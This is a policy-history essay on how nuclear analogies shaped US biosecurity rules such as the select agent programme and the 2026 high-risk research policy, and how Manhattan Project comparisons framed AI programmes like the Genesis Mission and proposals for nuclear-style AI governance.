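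The Fink report also recommended a national advisory board, and the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004. The board could only advise. Its best-known case came in 2011, after two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it spread more easily between mammals. The board first recommended that journals leave out the details, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions of the papers. The same month, the government introduced a policy that combined the Fink report's approach with a list of agents. Officials would review seven kinds of experiment, but only on the 15 agents listed.

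### "Nuclearization" and its critics

In *The "Nuclearization" of Biology Is a Threat to Health and Security* (2009), Franz, Ehrlich and colleagues date the first use of the nuclear model in biology to the 1997 rules. They describe the model as guarding rare ingredients and screening the people who work with them. They argue that it has worked for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states can readily produce. Biological agents, by contrast, are cheap and easy to get, and the tools for altering them have already reached secondary schools. In their view, "proliferation of the biotechnologies is essentially complete".

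They also argue that a rule meant to stop perhaps one person in ten million burdens every legitimate scientist, and that nobody can measure the value of the research it discourages. They warn that too much regulation could leave the country more vulnerable, because vaccines and treatments are the main defence against any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist at Fort Detrick, had sent the anthrax letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A national commission then called for more attention to the "insider threat", and the government considered extending to civilian laboratories the kind of reliability programme it used for people who handle nuclear weapons. The five authors all sat on the biosecurity advisory board, which had just advised against this. Four of them were scientists, and David Franz had once commanded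 the laboratory where Ivins worked. They knew the subject well, but they also belonged to the profession that the programme would burden.

The Ivins case complicates both sides' arguments. He had authorised access and no criminal record, so a locked freezer and a database check would not have stopped him. But if he was guilty, the material came from a government laboratory rather than from nature or a school, which suggests that access to good cultures matters. Harris similarly writes that collecting a pathogen from soil or a sick animal takes technical skill. Guarding cultures may not stop a capable state, but it hinders a person who could use a ready-made culture and could not isolate one.

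The authors accepted some nuclear comparisons. During the bird flu dispute in 2012, all five signed a statement by members of the advisory board that compared their situation to that of physicists in the 1940s and to Asilomar. They wanted scientists and governments to discuss the risks urgently, and the physicists' example suited that purpose. In 2009 they had objected to a different implication of the nuclear comparison, that the government should control microbes as it controls bomb material.

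### Skill as a barrier

Franz and colleagues think the nuclear model fails because biological weapons are too easy to make. Two scholars who studied how weapons scientists worked also doubt that guarding materials is enough, but for nearly the opposite reason.

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel examined how scientists carried out alarming experiments such as the poliovirus work. Commentators had treated the poliovirus paper as a recipe anyone could follow. Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that they relied on skills people learn by working beside someone who already has them, and that even experienced members of the laboratory could not always repeat a step. She thinks American intelligence analysts overestimated the danger because they counted equipment and publications and paid little attention to these skills.

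Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She found that Soviet managers who moved production to a new site needed years to get it working, although they had written procedures and could bring in experienced staff. Secrecy made this harder by preventing people from sharing what they knew. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but nobody fell ill when it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993.

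If they are right, governments should watch teams of experienced people at least as closely as they watch vials. In that case, one nuclear policy carries over quite well. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research, at first mainly because they feared nuclear experts would go to work for other countries. They later included biologists. Harris reports that an international partnership funded more than 4,000 research projects and related activities for former Soviet scientists.

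Both books rely on programmes that ended decades ago, and both came out before AI models could help someone troubleshoot an experiment. In April 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took a written test of practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. Newer models are much more capable. An AI model cannot give a novice manual skill, but the barrier Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described also included much knowledge that experts never wrote down, and that part has probably shrunk.

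### Money, accidents and unlisted diseases

The Center for Biosecurity in Baltimore found that federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly half a billion dollars in the 2001 budget year to about $7.6 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure includes money for a fund to buy vaccines and drugs over several years, so it overstates the lasting increase.

Many microbiologists thought biodefence funding distorted their field. In March 2005, 758 of them signed an open letter to the director of NIH. They had counted 497 grants since 2001 for work on the bacteria that the government considered likely weapons, compared with 33 in the previous five years. Grants for other disease-causing bacteria had fallen by 27%. NIH replied that biodefence money was an addition to its budget, not a diversion from other work, and disputed how the signatories had classified the grants.

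Natural outbreaks were also funded, though. In November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu. His homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, later said that Bush had read a history of the 1918 pandemic that summer and told her the country needed a plan. He also had a current reason, since bird flu was spreading in Asia. By the 2014 budget, according to the same Baltimore researchers, 88% of the $6.69 billion classed as civilian biodefence went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as hospital preparedness. The early imbalance seems to have been real but had become much smaller. CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS* reports that in 2026 government auditors were still urging the health department to improve its detection of new diseases, and CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes the agencies' own request for more preparedness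 money.

A government that followed the nuclear model consistently would also have kept the number of sites small. Biodefence money instead paid to build new high-containment laboratories and train thousands more people to handle dangerous agents. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that no agency was responsible for knowing how many such laboratories existed. This growth is hard to attribute to a nuclear analogy and easier to explain by fear of bioterrorism and universities' wish for research money.

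More laboratories mean more chances for accidents. The select agent programme received 273 reports of releases in 2024, compared with 193 in 2018 according to government records published by Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group. The rise may reflect better reporting. A "release" can mean that a worker might have been exposed inside the laboratory, and none of the 2024 cases led to illness or spread outside. Neither year had any reports of theft, the danger that had prompted the rules.

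Accidents with organisms that are not select agents get less scrutiny. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year worldwide, but it is not a select agent. The virus that causes Covid-19 has killed more than a million Americans, but it is also not on the list, except for certain laboratory hybrids. Guarding it against theft would have been pointless because it was already spreading widely among the public. A list of things worth stealing will leave out the diseases that do the most harm, which becomes a problem when officials treat it as a list of everything that matters. A former adviser to a congressional biotechnology commission, writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (2026), says that much research gets limited oversight while a small share gets substantial oversight. In the same forum, a former FBI agent writes that in his experience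 the earliest warnings "never came from select-agent lists or static rules" but from scientists who noticed something odd.

### Did the nuclear analogy shape the rules?

The dates only modestly support the steering view. Franz and colleagues used the phrase "nuclear model" twelve years after the first rules, and they quote no legislator from 1996 who compared a microbe with plutonium. By 1996, however, officials had for half a century grouped biological weapons with nuclear ones as "weapons of mass destruction", a term that a United Nations commission defined in 1948 to include atomic, chemical and biological weapons. This grouping resembles what Jordan Branch calls a foundational metaphor, because nobody has to argue that germs and bombs are alike once they are in the same category and the same offices deal with both.

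That category visibly affected at least one measure, UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which was passed in 2004 and requires every country to control materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By the end of 2014, Harris reports, 173 countries had described the steps they were taking, most of which concerned nuclear or chemical materials. Governments evidently found a common set of duties harder to apply to biological materials.

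Britain, unlike the United States, already had a national laboratory regulator before 2001. Edwards describes how this health and safety regulator had legal powers over all laboratories and dealt with dangerous pathogens mainly as a hazard to workers and the public. After the anthrax letters, Parliament added a list of agents and gave the police a role in security, but laboratory practice barely changed. When foot and mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in 2007, the review that followed did not give the regulator new anti-terrorism duties. Like the United States, Britain adopted a list and security checks, but it did not build its system around them. The difference may owe less to language than to Britain's existing regulator, since American officials had to create one in the middle of a terrorism scare.

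Some of the programme's features came from outside nuclear policy. The Patriot Act's list of people barred from handling select agents repeats, often almost word for word, federal law's list of people barred from owning guns. A group of exporting countries had agreed on a list of pathogens in 1992, as part of a scheme that began after Iraq used chemical weapons. The inventory rules and the reliability assessments for Tier 1 staff more closely resemble nuclear rules, and the army based its programme for screening biological workers on the one for nuclear weapons. Scientists have criticised the inventory rules and reliability assessments more than the programme's other features.

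The anthrax letters remain the strongest rival explanation for the rest, because they explain why Congress acted in 2001 and 2002 after leaving gaps in the 1997 rules for years. Even a government that had never built a nuclear weapon would probably have restricted access to anthrax after someone mailed it to the Senate, as governments do with explosives and poisons. But the letters do not explain why inventories became so important, since counting vials would have done little to prevent or solve the crime. The nuclear analogy probably had the most influence on details like this, while the decision to regulate owed more to the attacks.

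### From listed microbes to dangerous outcomes

In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to replace the policy on risky biological research, which he said had let "dangerous gain-of-function research" continue with too little oversight. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The order came out of the long dispute over whether Covid-19 had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and had little to do with nuclear weapons.

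The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), it replaces oversight based on a limited list of pathogens with oversight based on the possible consequences of research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and bans federal funding for any work that is likely to produce one of them and could seriously harm society. A single independent body will review projects that come close to meeting these criteria. Fink's committee had proposed a similar approach 22 years earlier, although it wanted most such experiments reviewed rather than banned. The select agent rules remain in force because Congress put them into law.

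A list has the great advantage that a scientist can check whether an organism is on it. Under the new policy, scientists instead have to predict what an experiment might produce, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report a banned result. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

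The policy also applies only to institutions that take federal money. It encourages others to follow it, and notes that stopping all such work would need a new law. Research done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern, although the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

In August 2026, NIH also published a draft policy to replace the other half of the system, the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the current guidelines apply to genetically modified material, while the new policy would cover all biohazards, including natural microbes that cause disease in people. NIH's summary of the changes (2026) adds that institutions would have to report any confirmed or possible infection acquired in a laboratory. These changes would close much of the gap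 in oversight between guarded agents and everything else, at least at institutions where NIH funds some of the research.

Equipment has had less attention than either microbes or experiments. From 2022 to 2025 the federal health and agriculture departments, which run the select agent programme, sold 1,316 pieces of used laboratory equipment, nine of them subject to export controls. The departments concentrated on making sure the equipment was clean and did not assess whether buyers might misuse it. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'* reports that GAO investigators used fake identities to acquire four items that experts considered a risk.

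The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any measures to strengthen it must now cover threats from AI and threats to agriculture as well as more familiar ones. In December 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the convention's members in Geneva that it had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to follow advances in science (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). A scientific body may be easier to establish than a way to verify compliance, because governments could agree to it without letting anyone into their laboratories.

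## The Manhattan Project as a model for AI programmes

Officials who regulated microbes borrowed ideas from the way governments guard nuclear weapons, but advocates of large AI programmes have borrowed from the way the United States built the first ones. Donald Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy runs the mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The comparison is explicit in the programme's founding document, whereas critics of biosecurity policy had to infer the nuclear model from the rules.

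### What the Manhattan Project was

The Manhattan Project had one purpose, to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War before Germany did. The work started slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of such a weapon, and Roosevelt set up a small committee. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the head of the American programme filed away an important British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists, and the United States spent only $15 million in three years. In September 1942 the Army put General Leslie Groves in charge, and the work received a high priority rating. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times as much.

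Ord puts the cost of the whole American effort at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. This equalled about nine days of American military spending during the war. Spending on the project peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product (GDP). In June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about 500,000 worked on it at one time or another.

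Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, took 60% of the money. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took 20%. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs, took only 4%.

The government owned these sites and hired companies to run much of the work. The historian Steven Shapin describes how the Army vetted staff, fenced off the installations, censored communications and told people only what they needed to know for their jobs. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the project. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's scientific administrator, warned that defending it before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so the early money came from funds that the president could spend as he liked.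 The project eventually cost about five times the $400 million that Bush had estimated.

The project also had a clear end point. Its scientists tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Ord's figures suggest about 140,000 deaths in Hiroshima within five months and about 60% as many in Nagasaki. A civilian commission took over the sites in 1947, and they passed to the Department of Energy when Congress created it in 1977.

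### From cancer to artificial intelligence

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein lists later calls for a Manhattan Project on cancer, AIDS, solar power, fusion, global warming, cyber security, nutritional supplements and protecting the island of Manhattan from rising seas. He searched Google's collection of digitised books and found that such phrases were rare during the Cold War and became more common after the Soviet Union fell. Jamie Gorelick's 1996 request for an "equivalent of the Manhattan Project" against hackers fits that pattern.

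Wellerstein thinks most people who use the phrase "Manhattan Project" mean little more than a big government investment. He also points out that nobody could have called publicly for the original project, because its security officers would have silenced them.

Comparisons of AI to the Manhattan Project were already common by 2019, when the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina collected examples in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. They cite an article in The Hill by Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and a 2018 conference at which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced $2 billion for AI over five years. Ron Brachman, who had once led DARPA's work on cognitive systems, said at the conference that it would probably take a Manhattan Project to build an AI system as competent as a three-year-old.

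In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that the US government would start an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which he called "The Project". He expected AI systems to be able to do any intellectual job within a few years, and the government to conclude that no start-up could be trusted with them. Sometime between late 2026 and 2028, he thought, a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed.

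That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Chessen and Martell, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating, and Groves had needed a priority rating too. But the commission did not propose taking over the companies or hiding the programme from Congress.

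In April 2025 the Energy Department offered 16 of its sites for AI data centres, and its secretary, Chris Wright, called the global AI race "the next Manhattan project". Wright mainly wanted to win the race, by inviting companies onto federal land, whereas Aschenbrenner had stressed secrecy and government control. People who agree that AI needs a Manhattan Project may therefore want nearly opposite things from the government.

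### How Genesis compares with the original

The Genesis Mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The mission does not set out to build AGI. The Department of Energy is building a shared platform of computers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories, and has chosen 26 challenges for researchers to tackle with it. These include delivering fusion energy sooner, predicting water supplies and digitising old nuclear records.

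On 22 July 2026 the department held a summit to announce the first projects. *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis by then, and that the department had selected 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Universities led 168 of them, the department's national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (Department of Energy, 2026). The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to make nuclear power stations cheaper and quicker to build.

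| Feature | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | An atomic bomb | Twice as much output from American science, through a platform and 26 challenges |
| Money | $1.83 billion at the time, about $30 billion in 2016 prices | More than $5 billion in federal commitments by July 2026 |
| People | About 125,000 employees at the peak | Teams from 342 institutions in the first 278 projects |
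| Leadership | An Army general | The Energy Department, with the White House science adviser in overall charge |
| Ownership | Government sites, with companies as contractors | Government laboratories, with models and computing from private partners |
| Secrecy | Hidden from the public and most of Congress | An open competition, with security rules for sensitive data |
| End point | A working bomb | No single test of success, but a report to the president every year |

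Chessen and Martell estimate that 0.4% of GDP would now be about $100 billion a year. The $5 billion that agencies had announced for Genesis would be about a twentieth of that, even if they spent it all in one year. On Ord's figures, one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge cost nearly $8 billion in 2016 prices, more than the total announced for Genesis.

The difference in aims matters more for how the two programmes are run. Groves did not know whether uranium or plutonium would give him a bomb first, so he paid for both and moved money to whichever was falling behind. The two bombs were ready within days of each other. A manager can do this only when everyone agrees on what counts as finished. The Institute for Progress remarks that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26", and adds that the department's call for applications listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.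 It recommends choosing fewer goals and giving them numerical targets, but expects resistance from laboratories that lose out and from the members of Congress who represent them.

In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 larger projects worth $159 million, along with several smaller ones. It had chosen 297 projects in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The larger ones include a computer model of an experimental fusion device, microchips that can survive in space, and a database of the shapes of RNA molecules. The department had begun to describe all this as "Super Intelligence" for science, though most of it looks like the ordinary work of a research funder, done with better tools.

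The order most resembles the Manhattan Project in its urgency. Trump gave the department 60 days to list its challenges, 90 days to count its computers and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one problem. But the last deadline was "subject to available appropriations", a constraint that Groves hardly faced.

### The dispute over research money

Trump's order set no budget, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted. The Institute for Progress found that most of the money for the platform and the first call for projects came from the department's regular budget. Congress had separately provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency that manages nuclear weapons. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that the $293 million the department announced in March 2026 was not new investment.

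If Genesis draws on the department's existing budget, other research may get less money. The journalist Adrian Cho reported in 2025 that scientists feared officials would form the department's new offices for AI and fusion from parts of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one observer told him. The American Institute of Physics reported that Representative Deborah Ross welcomed Genesis at a congressional hearing but warned that cuts elsewhere in the department would damage it.

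The 2027 budget request gave them more reason to worry. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the administration wanted to cut the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion, with a 54% cut for its biological and environmental research. It also asked for $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office, mostly to support three supercomputers, and proposed taking that money from hydrogen projects. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, the policy researcher Asad Ramzanali called the Genesis funding a good thing but worried about the same budget's proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, which had paid for much of the early research behind AI.

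In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme. Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as diversion. The department drew most of the 26 challenges from work already under way in its laboratories, so some of the money may have stayed with the same projects under new names. A physicist whose field has little use for AI could still lose a grant if managers now prefer proposals that fit Genesis. The budget request shows that the administration does want to shift priorities, but Congress decides how much the department can spend. By the middle of 2026 the House of Representatives had signalled that it would not provide the extra $1.2 billion, and the Senate had not decided.

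John Robb dismissed "digital Pearl Harbor" as a term used to get funding. The Manhattan Project analogy has so far not been very effective at getting funding for Genesis, Trump's AI programme. Trump compared the programme to the building of the atomic bomb but did not ask Congress for money for it.

### Did the analogy choose the Energy Department?

The Manhattan Project is a flattering comparison for the Energy Department, which owns Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Trump's order itself describes the wartime project as "a critical basis" for the department and its laboratories. Arguably, anyone who thinks of AI as another atomic bomb will naturally give the job to the Energy Department, because it maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

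The Department of Energy's role probably has a different explanation, because the department wanted it before Trump returned to office and before Wright began talking about the next Manhattan Project. Under Joe Biden, it had proposed a large programme to apply AI to science, energy and security, known as FASST, which never got past planning. The department also had qualifications that could have justified choosing it without the analogy: 17 laboratories, some of the world's fastest computers, huge collections of scientific data and long experience with classified work.

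The administration also used other analogies. On the day Trump signed the order, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told reporters that Genesis was the largest gathering of federal scientific resources "since the Apollo program". A year later Gil was talking about an "Internet of Science", which describes a shared platform for thousands of researchers better than the Manhattan Project or Apollo does. The programme stayed in the same department throughout, although the Apollo analogy would have pointed to NASA if the choice of analogy had decided who would run it.

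Genesis has few design features that make sense only for a bomb. A programme that copied the Manhattan Project would have had one commander, one product and very little contact with the public, whereas Genesis has a competition open to universities in every state. Its rules for vetting users and protecting data resemble wartime practice, but the Department of Energy would need them anyway for nuclear weapons research.

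On this evidence, the department chose the analogy. The Manhattan Project itself affected Genesis through the laboratories it left behind. These laboratories would have been just as useful for AI research if Trump had compared the programme to the Apollo missions or made no comparison.

The US-China commission's proposal for a national AGI programme is better potential evidence that analogies steer policy, because no such programme existed yet. But a commission that studies competition with China would probably have wanted one even without the analogy. Congress had not created the programme by December 2026.

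### Martin and Halina's objections, seven years on

In 2019, Martin and Halina named five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project. AI has since changed enough to affect several of those differences.

Physicists had worked out the principles of fission before Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project, and most of the remaining work was engineering. In 2019 nobody knew what principles would produce general intelligence, so a crash programme to build it would have been a gamble. AI has since become more like the bomb in this respect, because companies have learned that models improve fairly predictably as they use more computing power and data. Engineers still cannot explain much of what happens inside the models, but a government that wanted better ones would now know roughly what to buy.

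The scale of funding has changed even more. Martin and Halina doubted that AI would attract as much investment as the Manhattan Project, except perhaps worldwide over several decades. The largest national strategies they knew of came to nearly $2 billion. The Institute for Progress now puts industry's investment in new AI data centres at over $100 billion, several times what the Manhattan Project cost, though competing private companies are spending it.

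This does little to weaken their point about people. Refugees from Europe joined a strong generation of American physicists, and the war brought most of them into one project under military discipline. AI researchers work for rival employers and respond to commercial incentives. A government could bring them together only by paying or compelling them to leave their employers, and Martin and Halina thought many advocates of AI development would be horrified by the suggestion. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA have signed agreements to cooperate on Genesis, but these fall far short of joining it.

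The objection about goals has also held up. Everyone who saw the test in New Mexico knew the bomb worked, but researchers still have no agreed test for AGI. The commission's programme could therefore spend money for years without any agreement on whether it had finished.

The last difference they listed was that fear of Hitler drove the Manhattan Project's scientists, and they thought no worry about AI could equal it. Aschenbrenner would disagree, since he considers superintelligence decisive for national survival. The difference rests more on a judgement about how dangerous AI will become than on facts about the two cases.

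Martin and Halina accept the analogy in one discouraging respect: the Manhattan Project built a weapon but failed to manage it. A group of its scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which warned of an arms race and urged the government not to use the bomb in war, but officials used it anyway. AI researchers may have as little say over what becomes of their work.

### Apollo and the electrical grid

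Matt Chessen, a technology policy fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, want a national AGI programme but think the commission should have modelled it on the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. At its height, Apollo took about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, but it was civilian and public, and it produced technologies with many uses.

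They have two main worries about the Manhattan model. First, they expect the public to distrust a secret, military AI programme, because they blame the slow growth of American nuclear power partly on its association with the bomb. Second, a contest to build enormous facilities might favour China, which plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is adding electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. They think a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. The programme they propose would include AI education, safety research, more power stations, and local offices to help small businesses, like those that advise American farmers.

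Some of this has little to do with Apollo. NASA had a single goal, to land on the moon before the end of the 1960s, and it was racing the Soviet Union. It did not have to spread its technology to small businesses. The farm advice offices are a better precedent for that, though they have less rhetorical appeal. Wellerstein adds that many Americans at the time saw Apollo as expensive Cold War propaganda. He suggests the Human Genome Project as another model, because government laboratories, universities and companies all worked on it and its main product was a set of tools for later research. Genesis is trying to do something similar.

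Martin and Halina prefer the electrical grid as an analogy for AI. Private companies built it piece by piece and argued over its form, and it could not work on a large scale until governments regulated it. Its effects were enormous but spread out. Critics of Aschenbrenner have made a similar comparison, noting that every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, yet no government ever moved the electrical engineers to a secret site. Armed forces usually buy general technologies on the open market and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber.

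Whether this answers Aschenbrenner depends on how much further work an advanced AI model needs before it has military value. If it needs a lot, governments can guard that work and leave the rest of the industry alone. If someone who steals the model can use it at once to design weapons or attack networks, the comparison with the electricity grid fails, because a thief couldn't use a power station to do much harm.

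### What secrecy achieved at Los Alamos

Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to guard their research far more closely. The Manhattan Project is an odd model for this because its most dangerous secrets reached the Soviet Union.

John Cairncross, a British official, gave Moscow a summary of the British bomb research in September 1941, at about the time American scientists got it. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed on detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports that historians often credit them with saving the Soviet programme one or two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* considers the spies less important, because the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without them.

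The Manhattan Project's secrecy itself revealed information to the Soviet Union. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that leading physicists had stopped publishing and concluded that America was working on a bomb. In August 1945 the American government released an official account of the project, and a later edition left out one sentence about a problem with reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned that the problem mattered.

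Because of this history, Ord rejects leaving safety work until just before AI becomes powerful. He thinks even a company as well guarded as Los Alamos would see its key ideas leak within about two months to two years, leaving it almost no time to work on safety before rivals caught up.

The Soviet Union had unusual advantages in spying on the project. It was an American ally during the war, and many Western intellectuals sympathised with communism, so most of its spies worked for their beliefs and some were offended when it offered them money. Ord admits that a future rival may not find such willing helpers, but he expects spying to work well anyway. AI is also more vulnerable to theft because a trained model is a computer file. A thief who copies it has the finished product and needs only powerful computers to run it, whereas a spy who copied the plans of the bomb still needed a country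 that could make plutonium.

The project's secrecy was more effective at keeping out Americans than foreign spies. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that its leaders cared more about avoiding oversight at home than about stopping espionage. Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists had thought harder than the politicians about an arms race. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender on known terms, but the petition never reached him.

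Wellerstein describes how the purpose of the bomb changed in secret. The project began as a way to deter Germany and ended with the bombing of Japan, and fewer than a dozen people ever discussed whether to use the bomb there. A secret AI programme could change its purpose in the same way. Genesis has other faults, but it publishes its list of projects.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

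The fear behind the Manhattan Project, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, turned out to be mistaken. In June 1942 German leaders decided against a full bomb programme because they expected it to take too long to affect the war and it would have used workers and materials they needed for other weapons. Leslie Groves took charge of the American project three months later.

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at RAND and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought the United States went on to make the same mistake with missiles. *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) describes the alarm after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, when the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach America. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack, and he was so sure war was coming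 that he did not join RAND's pension scheme. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of such Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty.

Some people who study AI risk base an argument on these two cases. In each, able and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a dictatorship and urged their own government to move fast. The other side was not racing, so the main result was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. A government that starts a Manhattan Project for AGI out of fear of China could likewise bring a dangerous technology into the world sooner, and have less time to make it safe.

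The argument is stronger for missiles than for the bomb. The refugees who pressed Roosevelt to act in 1939 had good reason to be afraid, because German scientists had just discovered fission and the German army had started a secret project. It is harder to excuse how little anyone did to find out more. Ord is puzzled that Britain and the United States went to great trouble to sabotage a plant that supplied the German programme but hardly spied on the programme until late in the war.

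The Manhattan Project continued after news reached Los Alamos that Germany had no bomb programme. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist there, heard this in late 1944 and resigned, the only scientist to leave for that reason. By then the government had built the project's factories, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

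When the US-China commission recommended its AGI programme in 2024, it spoke of "racing". The journalist Garrison Lovely found little evidence in its report that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI. That does not prove it wasn't, and Trump took a race for granted in his 2025 order. AI also differs from both earlier cases in ways that weaken the argument. Companies sell their models to the public, so each side can see roughly how good the other's are, which nobody could do with a secret bomb or a missile. American companies also compete with each other, so OpenAI and Google would keep racing even if everyone in Washington became convinced that China was not.

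Governments would still need to know whether a rival had started a secret programme much larger than its commercial ones. Satellite photographs did much to correct the missile estimates in 1961, because a launch site is hard to hide. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but analysts cannot see from a photograph what the people inside are training.

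## Nuclear arms control as a model for AI governance

People who want governments to restrain AI instead of building it faster also take their main precedents from the atomic bomb. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee the most powerful AI. A month later António Guterres said he liked the idea but that only governments could create such an agency. Others have looked to the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, or to the fear of retaliation that kept the two from attacking each other. These arrangements depended on different conditions, so it matters which one a proposal copies.

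### The Baruch Plan and its failure

In March 1946, when the United States was still the only country with the bomb, a US committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed handing the technology to an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. The committee's members doubted that inspectors could catch cheating in plants run by national governments. Under the proposal, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for.

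Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He opened by offering the delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His revisions added that countries breaking the rules should face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but Soviet diplomats wanted it to destroy them first. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

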